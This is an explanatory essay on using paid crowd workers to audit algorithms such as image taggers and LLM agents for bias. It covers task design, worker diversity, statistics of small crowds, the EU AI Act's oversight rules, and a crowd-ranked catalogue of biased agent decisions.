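# Auditing algorithms with crowds of lay people: task design, worker quality and speed

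## Microtasks, algorithm audits and the proposal to join them

Crowdsourced auditing checks how an algorithm behaves by showing its outputs to many people, usually strangers recruited online, and collecting their opinions. The algorithm may label photographs, rank job applicants or score borrowers. The people need no training in computing, and each answers only a question or two. In *Modular oversight methodology*, Kyriakou and Otterbacher (2024) proposed that software developers use such crowds to oversee the systems they build or buy.

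An earlier experiment from the same research circle in Cyprus illustrates the work involved. *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2019) used eight photographs of faces and the descriptive tags that Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, had produced for each. The researchers recruited 320 people in the United States, 20 women and 20 men per photograph, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments. Each participant saw one photograph and two lists of tags, one from Clarifai and one from human taggers, without being told where the lists came from. Participants had to imagine a dating site that used automatic tags to help members search profiles, say which list was fairer, and explain their answer. The job took about five minutes on average and paid one dollar.

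Most of the 320 chose the human list (213, or 67%), while 99 (31%) chose Clarifai's and eight could not tell. For six of the faces, between 65% and 93% preferred the human list, but only 48% did so for an attractive white woman and 28% for an attractive white man. Barlas and colleagues would not say which trait made the difference from just two such photographs. They asked people because no table lists the right words for a stranger's face, whereas someone checking an image search engine can compare the share of women among its pictures of doctors with labour statistics.

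### Microtasks and crowd platforms

Each of those 320 people did a microtask. *Crowdsourcing and Human-in-the-loop for IoT* (Ibáñez, Reeves and Simperl, 2019) defines microtasks as quick, simple, repeatable pieces of work, a definition Kyriakou and Otterbacher adopt. Volunteers can do them, often in parallel, without training or specialist knowledge. A macrotask takes many hours and requires someone who knows the field. Ibáñez and colleagues give the example of Kaggle, a site where companies post data-science problems as competitions, with a prize and a stated measure of success. The two differ in how much work one assignment gives one person, so an organiser can often either split a job into microtasks or assign it as a macrotask. For example, an expert who spent a week writing a report on Clarifai's treatment of faces would be doing a macrotask.

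Kaggle and Mechanical Turk are both crowd platforms, websites that connect people who post tasks with people willing to do them. Only some of these platforms pay. On FigureEight, another example from Ibáñez and colleagues, an organisation uploads images with instructions, and any registered member can answer for a few cents each time. The platform may show the same image to several people and report the most common answer. EyeWire's members are unpaid. They trace nerve cells through medical scans out of interest in the science, and the site uses points, badges and competitions to keep them coming back.

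"Volunteers" in the definition can only mean people who take up a task by choice, because some of them are paid. FigureEight's members are clearly doing microtasks, and they do so for money. The platforms that Kyriakou and Otterbacher name for their own proposal (Mechanical Turk, Prolific, Clickworker and Appen) also recruit people for pay, and the proposal budgets for this. "Worker" is the more neutral term because it covers both paid and unpaid people.

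An item is one piece of algorithmic behaviour shown to a worker, such as a photograph with its tags, and a judgment is one worker's answer about it. Redundancy is the number of workers who judge the same item. It was 40 in the Clarifai experiment.

### Audits and oversight

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an algorithm's outputs to find errors, bias or harm. Auditors may judge those outputs against the law, an industry's standards, or broader social and ethical values, according to *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), a study of election misinformation on YouTube. In the social sciences, an audit study is by definition an experiment, in which the researcher changes one variable and measures the effect. But *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that "algorithmic audit" has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including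 purely observational ones. The Clarifai experiment is an audit in this wide sense. Its stated aim was to learn how people judge fairness, but a developer deciding whether to use Clarifai in a dating app would want much the same answers.

Researchers usually sort audits by how the auditor accesses the system. In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code. In a scraping audit, a program sends the system repeated queries and records the results. A sock-puppet audit uses fake accounts, each with its own traits or habits, to see whether the system treats them differently. In a carrier-puppet audit, the test accounts act on a live system in ways that can affect its real users. A crowdsourced audit divides the testing among people hired through a crowd platform. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses these five categories. An older list in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen,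 DeVos and colleagues, 2021) omits carrier-puppet audits and includes the noninvasive user audit, in which researchers survey a system's users and infer from their experiences how it works.

Crowdsourcing is already common in algorithm audits. Among 62 audits that *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed, 30 used scraping, 16 crowdsourcing, 12 sock puppets, four code audits and three carrier puppets. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* says sock puppets are the most popular method because they give researchers the most control and avoid the cost of recruiting people. The point about cost is fair, but sock puppets came third in the 2021 count. Code audits remain rare, partly because companies keep their code private. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audit studies in which only one had inspected source code directly.

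The label "crowdsourced audit" covers two different jobs. In the first, workers use the system so that the auditor can see what it shows its users. Shen and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers hired Mechanical Turk workers to test whether shopping sites steered customers towards certain prices. The YouTube study also needed real people, because it set out to measure the misinformation in their own searches and recommendations. In the second job, workers give their opinion on outputs that the researchers already have, as they did in the Clarifai experiment. Kyriakou and Otterbacher want crowds to do this second job. A more conventional audit of the same kind of software needs no crowd of judges. *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, for example, compared the outputs of six commercial taggers on pictures of people and found that their behavior differed significantly.

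These workers also differ from the self-appointed auditors Shen and colleagues describe. When Twitter users suspected that the site's cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, they ran their own tests, argued over the results in public and chose what to try next. A hired crowd works on separate pieces of a problem that somebody else has defined, often without a clear idea of the audit's overall direction.

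Human oversight combines monitoring with the power to correct, override or stop the algorithm, whereas an audit can end with a finding that nobody acts on. Kyriakou and Otterbacher's framework, which has five phases from preparation to decision, is meant to provide oversight. They give the example of a developer who is considering building an outside image-tagging service into a product. If the crowd's judgments show that the service attaches stereotyped descriptions to photographs of darker-skinned people, the developer can write a workaround or drop the service. In this example, the workers monitor the service, but the power to act stays with the developer and any other stakeholders who take part.

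### Society-in-the-loop

The proposal was inspired by an idea from Iyad Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) starts from the older engineering notion of a human in the loop, a person who supervises an automated process and steps in at critical moments. That person spots and corrects misbehavior, as when a credit-scoring system turns down an adult because somebody mistyped the applicant's age. The person is also accountable, and so has a reason to keep mistakes few.

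In Rahwan's account, human-in-the-loop (HITL) supervision works well enough where everybody agrees on the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot that should land the plane safely. But people want different things from an algorithm that controls millions of driverless cars or filters the news for a whole country, and no single operator can settle their differences. Rahwan therefore proposed society-in-the-loop (SITL), which he summarized as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract". He borrowed the last term from political philosophy, where it means the agreement by which people accept a common authority on certain terms. For an algorithmic social contract, a society must agree on how to trade off values, such as security against privacy, or one notion of fairness against another. It must also agree on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens, for instance how passengers and pedestrians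 share the gains in safety from driverless cars.

Rahwan offered a research agenda but said little about who would be in the loop. Kyriakou and Otterbacher consider the full idea noble but impractical, since nobody can involve an entire society in checking one piece of software. They propose an approximation called diversity-in-the-loop. The developer chooses diversity factors, which are worker traits to track while composing the crowd. These include traits that are visible or easily recorded, such as age, sex and ethnicity, and deeper ones, such as technical skill, social background and values. If the judgments look insufficient or unrepresentative, the developer changes the factors and recruits again. Microtasks suit this plan because crowd platforms have people available at short notice and modest cost, and because small, separate tasks let the developer add workers as the audit proceeds.

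Kyriakou and Otterbacher's framework leaves out part of Rahwan's idea. Rahwan thought crowds could help work out what the terms of the contract might be, and pointed to a public survey that had gathered over 30 million decisions on how driverless cars should act in moral dilemmas. In the framework, the developer and other stakeholders settle the relevant ethics, norms and regulations during preparation, before they recruit any workers, and the crowd then judges the algorithm under those terms. Rahwan also compared society's role to that of citizens, who leave the details of government to others but can replace the people in charge. Workers on Mechanical Turk can't replace anyone, so they are closer to a panel of consultants than to an electorate. Their advice can still be valuable, but they represent society in a narrower sense.

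### The argument in four premises

Kyriakou and Otterbacher do not lay out their case as a formal argument. Put in that form, it has four premises:

1. People without special training can judge an algorithm's behavior in short, separate tasks.
2. A suitably diverse crowd of such people can stand in for society.
3. Choosing workers by traits such as current occupation gives a better crowd for the system in question.
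4. Choosing them in this way leaves the speed of microtask work intact.

Microtask crowdsourcing is therefore a practical means of human oversight, which developers can use to approximate society-in-the-loop before, during and after they develop a system.

A microtask is by definition a task that needs no training, but this doesn't establish the first premise. The premise also depends on whether judging an algorithm for bias or harm can be broken into microtasks, and the answer could well differ between a photo tagger and a system that advises on bail.

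The second premise depends heavily on what "stand in for" means. Kyriakou and Otterbacher write of simulating and approximating society, which is weaker than representing it the way a random sample does. They also say that no list of diversity factors could be complete and that researchers have yet to establish even a basic set, so "suitably" has no fixed meaning yet.

Their third premise is that recruiting people with specific characteristics, such as a particular current occupation, "might be helpful" and would keep the crowd "more sophisticated". They suggest that in a medical audit, doctors would work alongside the crowd rather than replace it. This premise is in tension with the one before it. A crowd of bank employees may know more about loan decisions than the general public does, but it will also be less like the public. Under the framework, the developer decides how to balance the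 two premises for each system.

The fourth premise is that crowdsourcing stays fast when the workers are selected. A selected crowd that took months to assemble would lose the main advantage of microtasks. Kyriakou and Otterbacher assert the premise in passing, remarking that choosing workers does not remove the nature of microtask crowdsourcing, which they gloss as the speed of completing a task. This could mean the time a worker spends on one task or the turnaround from posting the first task to having a usable result. A nurse may well answer a two-minute question in two minutes, like anybody else, but the turnaround also depends on how many nurses are active on the platform and how soon they take up the work. The premise is easy to grant for time per task, but a developer waiting for an answer needs the turnaround to be fast too.

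None of the four rests on a trial of the framework itself. Kyriakou and Otterbacher say that their framework is conceptual, and they leave its effectiveness and whether it scales to future research. Otterbacher has since helped to build a working tool on similar lines, a platform described in *KeepA(n)I* (Christoforou, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2025) on which a crowd examines the output of image taggers for social stereotypes. Crowd members report what stereotyping they see in the tags and whether they consider it a problem in the setting where the tagger is meant to be used.

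## What an audit by microtask requires

Kyriakou and Otterbacher's framework, the Modular Oversight Methodology, divides an audit into five phases: preparation, recruitment, inspection, review and decision. The "overseers", meaning the developer and any other stakeholders who take part, run the audit throughout. Workers join at recruitment and leave after judging their items.

One of the framework's examples is a developer who hopes to build an outside computer-vision service into a system for choosing among job candidates. Suppose the service is an image tagger, candidates send a photograph with their application, and recruiters see the tags next to it. The developer can't read the tagger's code and wants to know, before signing a contract, whether the tags will stereotype people.

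### Preparation

Most of the decisions fall in this phase. The overseers first settle the standard to judge by, which is their version of Rahwan's algorithmic social contract and also covers the aims of the system. They choose the crowd platforms, the number of workers and the budget. They pick the diversity factors, along with measures for following both the make-up of the crowd and its answers. They also design the task and gather its materials, such as a set of photographs of varied people. The developer then connects the tagger and the platforms to the audit software, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For the job-candidate system, the plan might look like this:

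| Decision | A possible choice |
|---|---|
| Standard | No tag may guess at a candidate's job, character or ability from looks |
| Access | Send 60 photographs to the tagger's API and store the tags with the date |
| Platform | Prolific |
| Workers and pay | 240 workers, ten photographs each, $12 an hour |
| Diversity factors | Sex, age, ethnicity, experience of hiring |
| Task | Look at a photograph with its tags, say whether any tag is stereotyped and whether that matters in hiring |
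| Measures | Share of workers who object, by photograph and by group of workers, with their written reasons |
| Who decides | The developer, a lawyer and a representative of job seekers |

If several vendors are competing for the contract, the developer can send them all the same photographs, as in the six-way comparison in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*.

These figures match the Clarifai experiment's 40 judgments per photograph and its rate of pay. At a minute per photograph, the wages come to $480, plus the platform's fee. That is cheap, but 40 judgments give only an imprecise estimate. Kyriakou and Otterbacher say the size of the crowd depends on the task's length and complexity, but they give no formula. As a rough guide, if half of 40 randomly chosen people object to a tag, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and for a subgroup of ten it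 is about 31 points. Crowd platforms don't supply random samples, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Covering every combination of diversity factors takes many workers. Two sexes, three age bands, four ethnic groups and a yes or no on hiring experience make 48 combinations, more than the number of people who see each photograph. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had involved users in checking AI products. Six of them had a similar difficulty deciding which groups mattered most. One team wanted help auditing an image search, but when it considered how identities overlap, the demographics "blew up into a billion different categories" and the team got lost. The developer of the job-candidate system would do better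 to choose two or three factors and have a reason for each.

The standard the overseers write also limits what the crowd can object to. One of the practitioners, who audited language software with marginalized communities, said that when developers lead an audit, they look for mistakes in the product, while some users may think it shouldn't exist at all. A worker who believes that recruiters should see no photographs, let alone tags, cannot say so in a task about individual tags. The developer can easily add a comment box, but the overseers will probably do nothing with such comments unless they agree beforehand on how to handle them.

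### The task in KeepA(n)I

A developer with this job might start from KeepA(n)I, a platform for auditing image taggers that Otterbacher helped to build. A forerunner, *OpenTag* (2020), also combined tagger audits with crowdsourcing and let users upload an image for analysis. KeepA(n)I came out of a €200,000 project that Christoforou and colleagues ran at CYENS, a Cypriot research centre, with the software company Algolysis. The project ended in June 2024. In July the team presented its "prototype platform", as the Open University of Cyprus called it in *KeepA(n)I Project Successfully Concludes, Showcasing Innovation in AI Bias Detection*. According to CYENS's *KeepA(n)I Project Results*, the audience were invited experts from Cypriot industry and academia, who were there to give their opinions of the idea. Such an event can show that the software runs and that experts find it interesting,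 but it doesn't test whether a crowd's verdict improves a developer's decision.

Christoforou and colleagues usefully separate two questions for the crowd, one descriptive (which stereotypes appear?) and one normative (are they a problem in this context?). The answers can differ. Workers might agree that "glamorous" is a stereotyped tag for a young woman, accept it in a library of stock photographs, and object strongly when a recruiter will see it. Asking both questions helps a developer find out which tags are stereotyped and whether workers object to them in hiring.

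Some stereotypes don't show up in single items. Otterbacher's example of a bias that the project should catch is a tagger that labels women "nurse" more often than "doctor". A worker who sees one woman tagged "nurse" can't tell whether a man in the same clothes would have been tagged "doctor". The developer can find the pattern without a crowd, by counting tags across matched photographs of women and men. The crowd's opinion matters in deciding whether the difference is acceptable. An audit by microtask therefore needs somebody to combine the individual items, and choosing which ones to show together is part of wording and designing the questions.

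Workers also have their own stereotypes. Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024) tested a way to detect these in crowd descriptions of pictures of people, using both free tags and answers to closed questions. Collecting both would help in an audit too. If a worker ticks "no stereotype" but describes the woman in the photograph as "probably a secretary", the overseers have reason to doubt the tick.

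The task can also upset workers, because the audit needs people to spend ten minutes looking for insulting descriptions of faces like their own. *Locating Risk* (2025) found that disclosure of these risks on crowd platforms remains ad hoc, although Prolific, for one, has tools for content warnings. The overseers should write the warning in this phase, along with the instructions, and let workers stop without losing their pay.

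### Recruitment and inspection

Recruitment begins when the overseers post the task. Workers with the chosen characteristics then answer for pay, and the overseers track who has taken part until the review is over.

All 12 practitioners told Deng and colleagues that their recruiting methods fell short even when they knew whom they wanted. Half relied heavily on personal networks or on users they already knew. One American company with few Asian employees had trouble finding people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries might offend. A crowd platform ought to help by reaching people beyond the developer's acquaintances, but Kyriakou and Otterbacher warn that some platforms have few members in certain regions and that some don't record traits such as socioeconomic status. All 12 practitioners had also run into privacy or legal limits on demographic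 data. For the tagger, the overseers may have to ask workers about their experience of hiring and take their word for it.

Paying people is easier for microtasks than for looser kinds of audit because the work can be counted, for example by the number of photographs. Every practitioner in the study already paid the people who helped with audits, and they found this straightforward when a task had a clear end. They were much less sure how to pay somebody for exploring a system freely or for chatting with other auditors. One team discussed rewarding people who gave a good amount of high-quality feedback, but dropped the idea because it couldn't define "good amount" or "high-quality".

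During inspection, the overseers watch the measures as answers come in and can return to recruitment with different diversity factors at any time. Suppose only six of the first 100 workers have ever hired anybody. The overseers can keep the existing answers and reserve the remaining 140 places for people with hiring experience. It is unclear whether those people would judge the tags differently, or how long it would take to find them.

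### Review and the way back

After the last worker finishes, the overseers study the counts and the written comments. If the answers look insufficient, they can recruit more workers.

The tagger attached the word "cleaner" to one photograph in the set, of a Black woman in a plain shirt. Forty workers judged the tag, ten of them Black. Four of the ten Black workers objected to it, and none of the other thirty did. A majority vote would pass the tag by 36 to 4, even though developers hire diverse crowds to find this kind of difference between groups.

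One practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues explained that in ordinary crowdsourcing "you would throw away a person" who keeps contradicting everybody else. In an audit, that person may have noticed something the others missed, as when "auditor number 39" is alone in finding a sentence offensive. All 12 interviewees described difficulty combining and interpreting what users report. A lone objector may also have misread the instructions, so the overseers have to look at who objected and why instead of believing every minority.

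Four objections out of ten are weak evidence. On the usual assumptions, the true share of Black workers who would object could be anywhere from 17% to 69%. This is a good reason to use the loop. If the overseers recruit 30 more Black workers and 16 of the 40 object in total, the range narrows to 26% to 55%. They can then say with some confidence that at least a substantial minority objects, but probably not a large majority.

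But the loop also lets a developer keep asking until a crowd gives the answer the developer wants. Kyriakou and Otterbacher set no limit on how often the overseers may go back, and they don't define "sufficient". Suppose that 60% of possible workers would object to the tagger, and that the developer will buy it unless more than half of a crowd of 40 objects. A single crowd would clear the tagger by chance about 13% of the time. If the developer hired up to three fresh crowds and stopped at the first favorable one, the tagger would be cleared about 34% of the time. If the developer instead committed to hiring all three crowds and pooling their 120 judgments, the chance would fall below 2%. Even an honest developer could keep hiring crowds, because an unwelcome result naturally raises the suspicion that the crowd was unrepresentative. The overseers should therefore decide during preparation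 what will send them back and how many times, and should report every round. A limit also keeps the turnaround time bounded.

Their report needs numbers as well as reasons. All 12 practitioners said they had to give managers and colleagues clear figures. When one of them offered developers "a complex story" instead of a percentage, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". But another had found that users' bad experiences persuaded business owners far better than numbers did. Engineers also need to know the reasons before they can fix anything. A practitioner who worked on recommendations wanted to know why people found one stereotyped, so the team could think about remedies. For the photograph above, the overseers might report that 16 of 40 Black workers and none of the 30 others objected to "cleaner", and then quote three or four of the comments.

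### Decision

In the final phase, the overseers decide what to do and produce reports, using the measures they agreed on at the start. Because only the vendor can retrain the tagger, their options are to filter out every tag that names an occupation, choose a different vendor, or do without tags. Where they make no repair, the framework relies on the people who use the finished system to contest and override its outputs. Here, a recruiter with 200 applications to read would have to see the tag "cleaner" under a photograph and ignore it, which is a lot to expect.

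The decision to approve a tagger also goes out of date. Barlas, Krahn and colleagues (2022), in *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, examined how commercial taggers had changed over time. The services had become more accurate overall in their use of gender-related tags, but error rates were still higher for images of Black people, and the researchers found that some taggers had begun to make more inferences about emotions, for example. A tagger approved in January could be noticeably different by December, under the same contract. The audits that the framework allows after release are therefore essential for a bought-in tagger. The developer should keep the 60 photographs, run them again at intervals, and recruit a new crowd when the tags change.

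### How much the reviewers must understand

A year before the framework, the same two researchers had tried to establish what human oversight requires in general. They ran 15 Google Scholar searches, took the first hundred results from each, and cut the 1,500 articles to 550 by relevance. They then chose five influential articles from the 550 to read closely, and sorted the requirements they found into five foundations: transparency, explainability, accountability, trust, and law and ethics. For instance, an overseer needs transparency to know what a system did, and accountability so that somebody has to answer for it.

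The agreement behind this list is weaker than it looks, though few people would dispute the list itself, because the philosopher Luciano Floridi co-authored three of the five articles and the selection criteria favored articles in line with European Union guidelines. The synthesis is more useful on who should take part. It recommends three groups: a team of experts from several disciplines, members of the public whom the system doesn't affect, and people whom it does. For the job-candidate system, these could be employment lawyers and psychologists, a general crowd, and people looking for work. The later framework is looser, adding experts only in domains that need them and leaving the overseers to make sure that affected people take part.

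According to a review of algorithmic accountability, the audience to which a system's owner answers must be able to understand the subject and engage with it critically. If the workers are that audience, this requirement seems to rule them out, because a microtask by definition requires no specialist knowledge.

The conflict is smaller if different people need to know different things. A worker can say that "cleaner" is an insulting guess without knowing how a neural network turns pixels into words, but does need to know that a recruiter will see it. The overseers must know how the tagger works with the rest of the system, how often the tag appears and what the law requires. This division of labor seems workable for a single tag. It is less convincing for a system that ranks candidates by a score, because a worker would have to understand what went into the score to interpret it.

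Some evidence suggests that explanation helps. Several practitioners told Deng and colleagues about users who had misunderstood their task or left out details that the team needed. Another team, which audited a recommendation system, got little critical feedback until it told users why it had designed the system as it had. Users then began to ask whether they wanted recommendations made that way at all, which was the kind of question the team had hoped for. But six of the 12 practitioners worried that too much guidance would teach users to think like the developers. One pointed out that users who are asked whether an output is biased against Asians or women may look for that and overlook everything else. Explanations also take time to read, and three pages of background would make a task too long to be a microtask.

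WeAudit, a workflow and platform from 2025, tries to give ordinary users this kind of support. Its designers noticed that earlier research had looked at what users need in an audit or what practitioners need, but rarely both. They studied both groups and used what they learned to design a system in which users audit AI individually and collectively. They then tested it with users for three weeks and interviewed practitioners who work on generative AI. WeAudit helped users notice possible harms, reflect on them, and describe them in ways that practitioners could act on.

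WeAudit is the only one of the three sources of requirements that tested a design with both lay auditors and practitioners. The five articles supply principles, and the interviews record what practitioners found difficult or wished for. All 12 practitioners interviewed were enthusiastic about the work and based in the United States, and most worked at large companies, so a small firm might well struggle more than they did. WeAudit's result is encouraging for lay auditors but less so for microtasks, because people who work on an audit for three weeks and discuss it with others can learn as they go, while a worker who judges ten photographs and leaves can't. A microtask could most easily borrow WeAudit's careful report form, which asks for a reason that an engineer can use.

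### The power to act

If the developer buys the tagger despite an unfavorable review, the workers can't prevent it, and most would never hear of it. They have monitored the tagger, which is one part of oversight, but they have no power to act on what they found.

European law makes a similar distinction. The EU AI Act classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 itself mentions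 those three qualities only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where, with limited exceptions, two such people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

The 240 workers wouldn't qualify as human oversight under Article 14, because they are untrained, have no authority over the recruiter or the software, and judge stored tags rather than a system in use. Their findings could still help the people who do qualify. If the audit shows that the tagger's occupation tags for Black women are guesses, the developer can say so in the instructions for recruiters, so that they know which tags to distrust.

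These duties don't apply yet. They were to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Until then the crowd's influence depends largely on the developer's good will, which may not be enough, judging by the interviews. Eight of the 12 practitioners told Deng and colleagues that companies would deal with some users' problems before others'. One said that complaints from a large group of researchers at a major institute would have to come before one from a single user at a community college. Another said that business teams sometimes ignored an audit if the reports came from outside the product's target audience. For the job-candidate system, the paying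 customers are employers, so the developer has a commercial reason to listen to them rather than to the applicants, whom the tags may harm.

The overseers can limit their own discretion. They could agree during preparation that, if more than a quarter of any group of at least 40 workers objects to a type of tag, the developer will either remove it or explain in writing why it is keeping it. They could also give the representative of job seekers a veto. Either arrangement would make the process much more like oversight, although the workers would still only be giving evidence.

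Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing another practice from computer security, in which an expert who finds a flaw reports it privately in return for money and a promised repair, and may publish it if the company misses the deadline. Several practitioners feared bad publicity from audits, so the threat of publication would probably influence companies. But the practice suits people who know what they have found, and each worker in the tagger audit has seen only ten of the 60 photographs, may not have learned the vendor's name, and has no access to the totals. Only the overseers could publish the result, so the developer would have to promise at the outset to release it by a fixed date, whatever it was.

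## Turning an algorithm's behaviour into short questions

Under the plan for the job-candidate system, workers say whether a tag is stereotyped and whether that matters in hiring. The developer could save money by asking only the first question and using a rule to infer the second answer. Whenever a worker reported that a tag guessed at someone's job, the developer would record an objection. If this worked, workers would only need to report what they see, and it would be easy to accept the premise that untrained people can judge an algorithm in short tasks.

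### Facts and verdicts

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested the shortcut on four made-up codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog rules, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each code, the researchers took 2,000 images or text snippets and collected 20 answers per item from Mechanical Turk workers under each of two conditions.

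In the descriptive condition, workers ticked whichever of the three features they saw, without knowing that a code existed. The researchers then applied the code themselves and counted a violation if a worker had ticked any feature. In the normative condition, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive answers produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Workers in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. They were less willing to say a feature was there, perhaps because the answer now amounted to an accusation, so the gap didn't come only from workers seeing a feature and forgiving it. The two conditions differed most on contentious items. Among the meals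 that divided workers in the descriptive condition, 63% got a significantly different verdict in the normative one.

Workers in the normative condition had more context, which might have explained the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group what the features were for (for example, that meals should be "healthy and wholesome") but didn't show them the code. This group's answers also differed from the normative ones, and the extra context made no significant difference for meals and dogs.

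A developer who infers objections from descriptive answers will therefore probably count too many. Subtracting a constant won't fix this, because the gap varies from item to item. Asking both questions, as KeepA(n)I does, is safer. None of the four codes concerned bias, though, so the gap could be larger or smaller for stereotyped tags.

### Ratings and choices

The developer also has to decide how workers should answer. A yes or no is simplest but records a mild stereotype and a vile one the same way. A rating from one to five separates them, but people use scales differently, so one worker may give a four to something another would give a two.

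Asking workers to choose between two items avoids this problem. *A reduced basis decomposition approach to efficient data collection* gives the example of a philosophy study in which participants saw pairs of vehicles and chose the worse violation of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park". Saying that a truck is worse than a bicycle would be easier for most people than scoring either out of five.

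The difficulty is the number of pairs. Sixty photographs make 1,770 of them, and 306 items make 46,665. Researchers usually collect a fraction of the possible choices and use the Bradley–Terry model to turn them into a ranking. The model gives every item a positive score, p. The probability that a worker chooses item i over item j is

pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose the tags "cleaner", "glamorous" and "tired" have scores of 4, 2 and 1. Workers asked which tag is worse would choose "cleaner" over "glamorous" 67% of the time (4 out of 6) and over "tired" 80% of the time (4 out of 5). In practice, researchers start with the choices and compute the scores that make those choices most likely. The scores can rank two items that no worker has compared. If workers choose "cleaner" over "glamorous" by two to one, and "glamorous" over "tired" by two to one, the model predicts that they would choose "cleaner"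 over "tired" by four to one.

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the ranking has no zero point. Sixty tags would have a best and a worst even if all of them were harmless or all were outrageous. A developer who wants to separate acceptable tags from unacceptable ones also needs to ask a yes-or-no question.

The model also uses one set of scores for the whole crowd, so it can hide a minority's view just as a majority vote can. If all 10 Black workers in a crowd of 40 chose "cleaner" as the worse tag and the other 30 chose "glamorous", the scores would show only that workers chose "glamorous" three times as often. The developer can fit the model to each group separately, but each ranking is then based on fewer choices. To check whether a ranking is stable, the developer can split the workers randomly into two halves, rank the items using each half's choices and compare the two rankings.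 *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), which analyzed 101 datasets of paired choices, describes this split-halves check as one of two widely used reliability estimates.

### A crowd ranks 306 cases of bias

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) used paired choices to audit AI agents, programs that let a large language model (LLM) make decisions on somebody's behalf. The aim was to find out whether agents act on stereotypes in everyday life, not only in much-studied settings such as hiring.

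The researchers took their activities from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts what Americans do into 17 domains. For each activity, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable actions, such as booking a clinic through an app or phoning another clinic first. Each scenario compared either six racial groups, three gender identities or five political ideologies. The model invented 20 people from each group and chose an action as each of them. The researchers then measured the gap between the group that chose an action most often and the group that chose it least. If the gap wasn't statistically significant, the model could try again with a new scenario, up to three times.

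This search produced 506 cases, each a scenario with a significant gap. Because the researchers searched for gaps and discarded scenarios without them, the number doesn't show how common such bias is. Most of the gaps weren't unique to GPT-5.4. When the researchers ran 306 of the scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in broadly the same order as on GPT-5.4 in 93% and 94% of cases, respectively.

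The crowd compared those 306 cases, six for every combination of domain and type of group. The researchers paid 500 American adults $3 each through Prolific. Participants saw two cases side by side, with a short description of the largest difference between groups, and clicked the one they thought should have priority in a review for AI bias. In August 2026, 199 people made ten choices each and could explain them in writing. In October, another 301 made 20 choices each without explanations. This gave 8,010 choices in total, and each case appeared in about 52 of them.

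Thirty of the pairs came up repeatedly, which let the researchers measure agreement. People who saw the same pair chose the same case 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A 62 to 38 split on every pair would produce about the same rate of agreement. One person's choice therefore predicts the next person's very poorly, but many choices together can still show which case most people prefer.

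The Bradley–Terry model placed 36 cases clearly above the average priority and 34 clearly below it. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, about 17 cases passed the same test, so perhaps a quarter of those 70 were placed there by chance. The other 236 could not be statistically distinguished from the average. A developer could reasonably use this ranking to decide which cases to look at first, but not to argue that the case in 120th place matters more than the one in 150th.

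### What the participants cared about

Participants most often gave the situation as the reason for their choice, but the domain of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, and 16 of the 17 domains contained at least one high-priority case. In the highest-priority case, set in a waiting room before a job interview, 13 of the 20 Pacific Islander personas joined the other applicants' conversation, while none of the White or Asian personas did. The lowest-priority case was about whether to read a child the afterword of a picture book.

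The size of the gap had surprisingly little influence on priority. The two were related only for political ideology, with a modest correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity. Participants cared more about unanimity, giving higher priority to cases in which all 20 personas in some group had made the same choice. They also favored cases the researchers had rated as higher-stakes. Together, the size of the gap, type of group, unanimity, stakes and how often the situation arises explained 30% of the variation in priority.

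A developer who reviewed the largest gaps first would therefore have followed a different order from the crowd's. Some participants gave good reasons that a computer wouldn't have supplied. One person put a case about meals ahead of one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats". But 68 of the 451 usable explanations described the chosen case as unusual, interesting or confusing. The instructions didn't define priority, so participants had to decide for themselves what it meant. An auditor who wants to know which case would do the most harm should ask participants that question.

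A more serious problem, also evident in the explanations, was that participants often considered whether a gap was true of real people, even though they knew the people in the scenarios were simulated. In 28 explanations, they dismissed a case because it seemed realistic.

In one scenario, a stranger tries the handle of the front door, and the person at home can speak through the doorbell or set off a siren. Sixteen of the 20 female personas chose the siren, compared with three of the 20 male ones. One participant objected that the AI had made women seem scared, while another thought it "definitely fits" that a woman would use the siren. Elsewhere, male personas called caregivers more often than female ones did. One participant objected to the absence of a stereotype there, saying the numbers were wrong because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".

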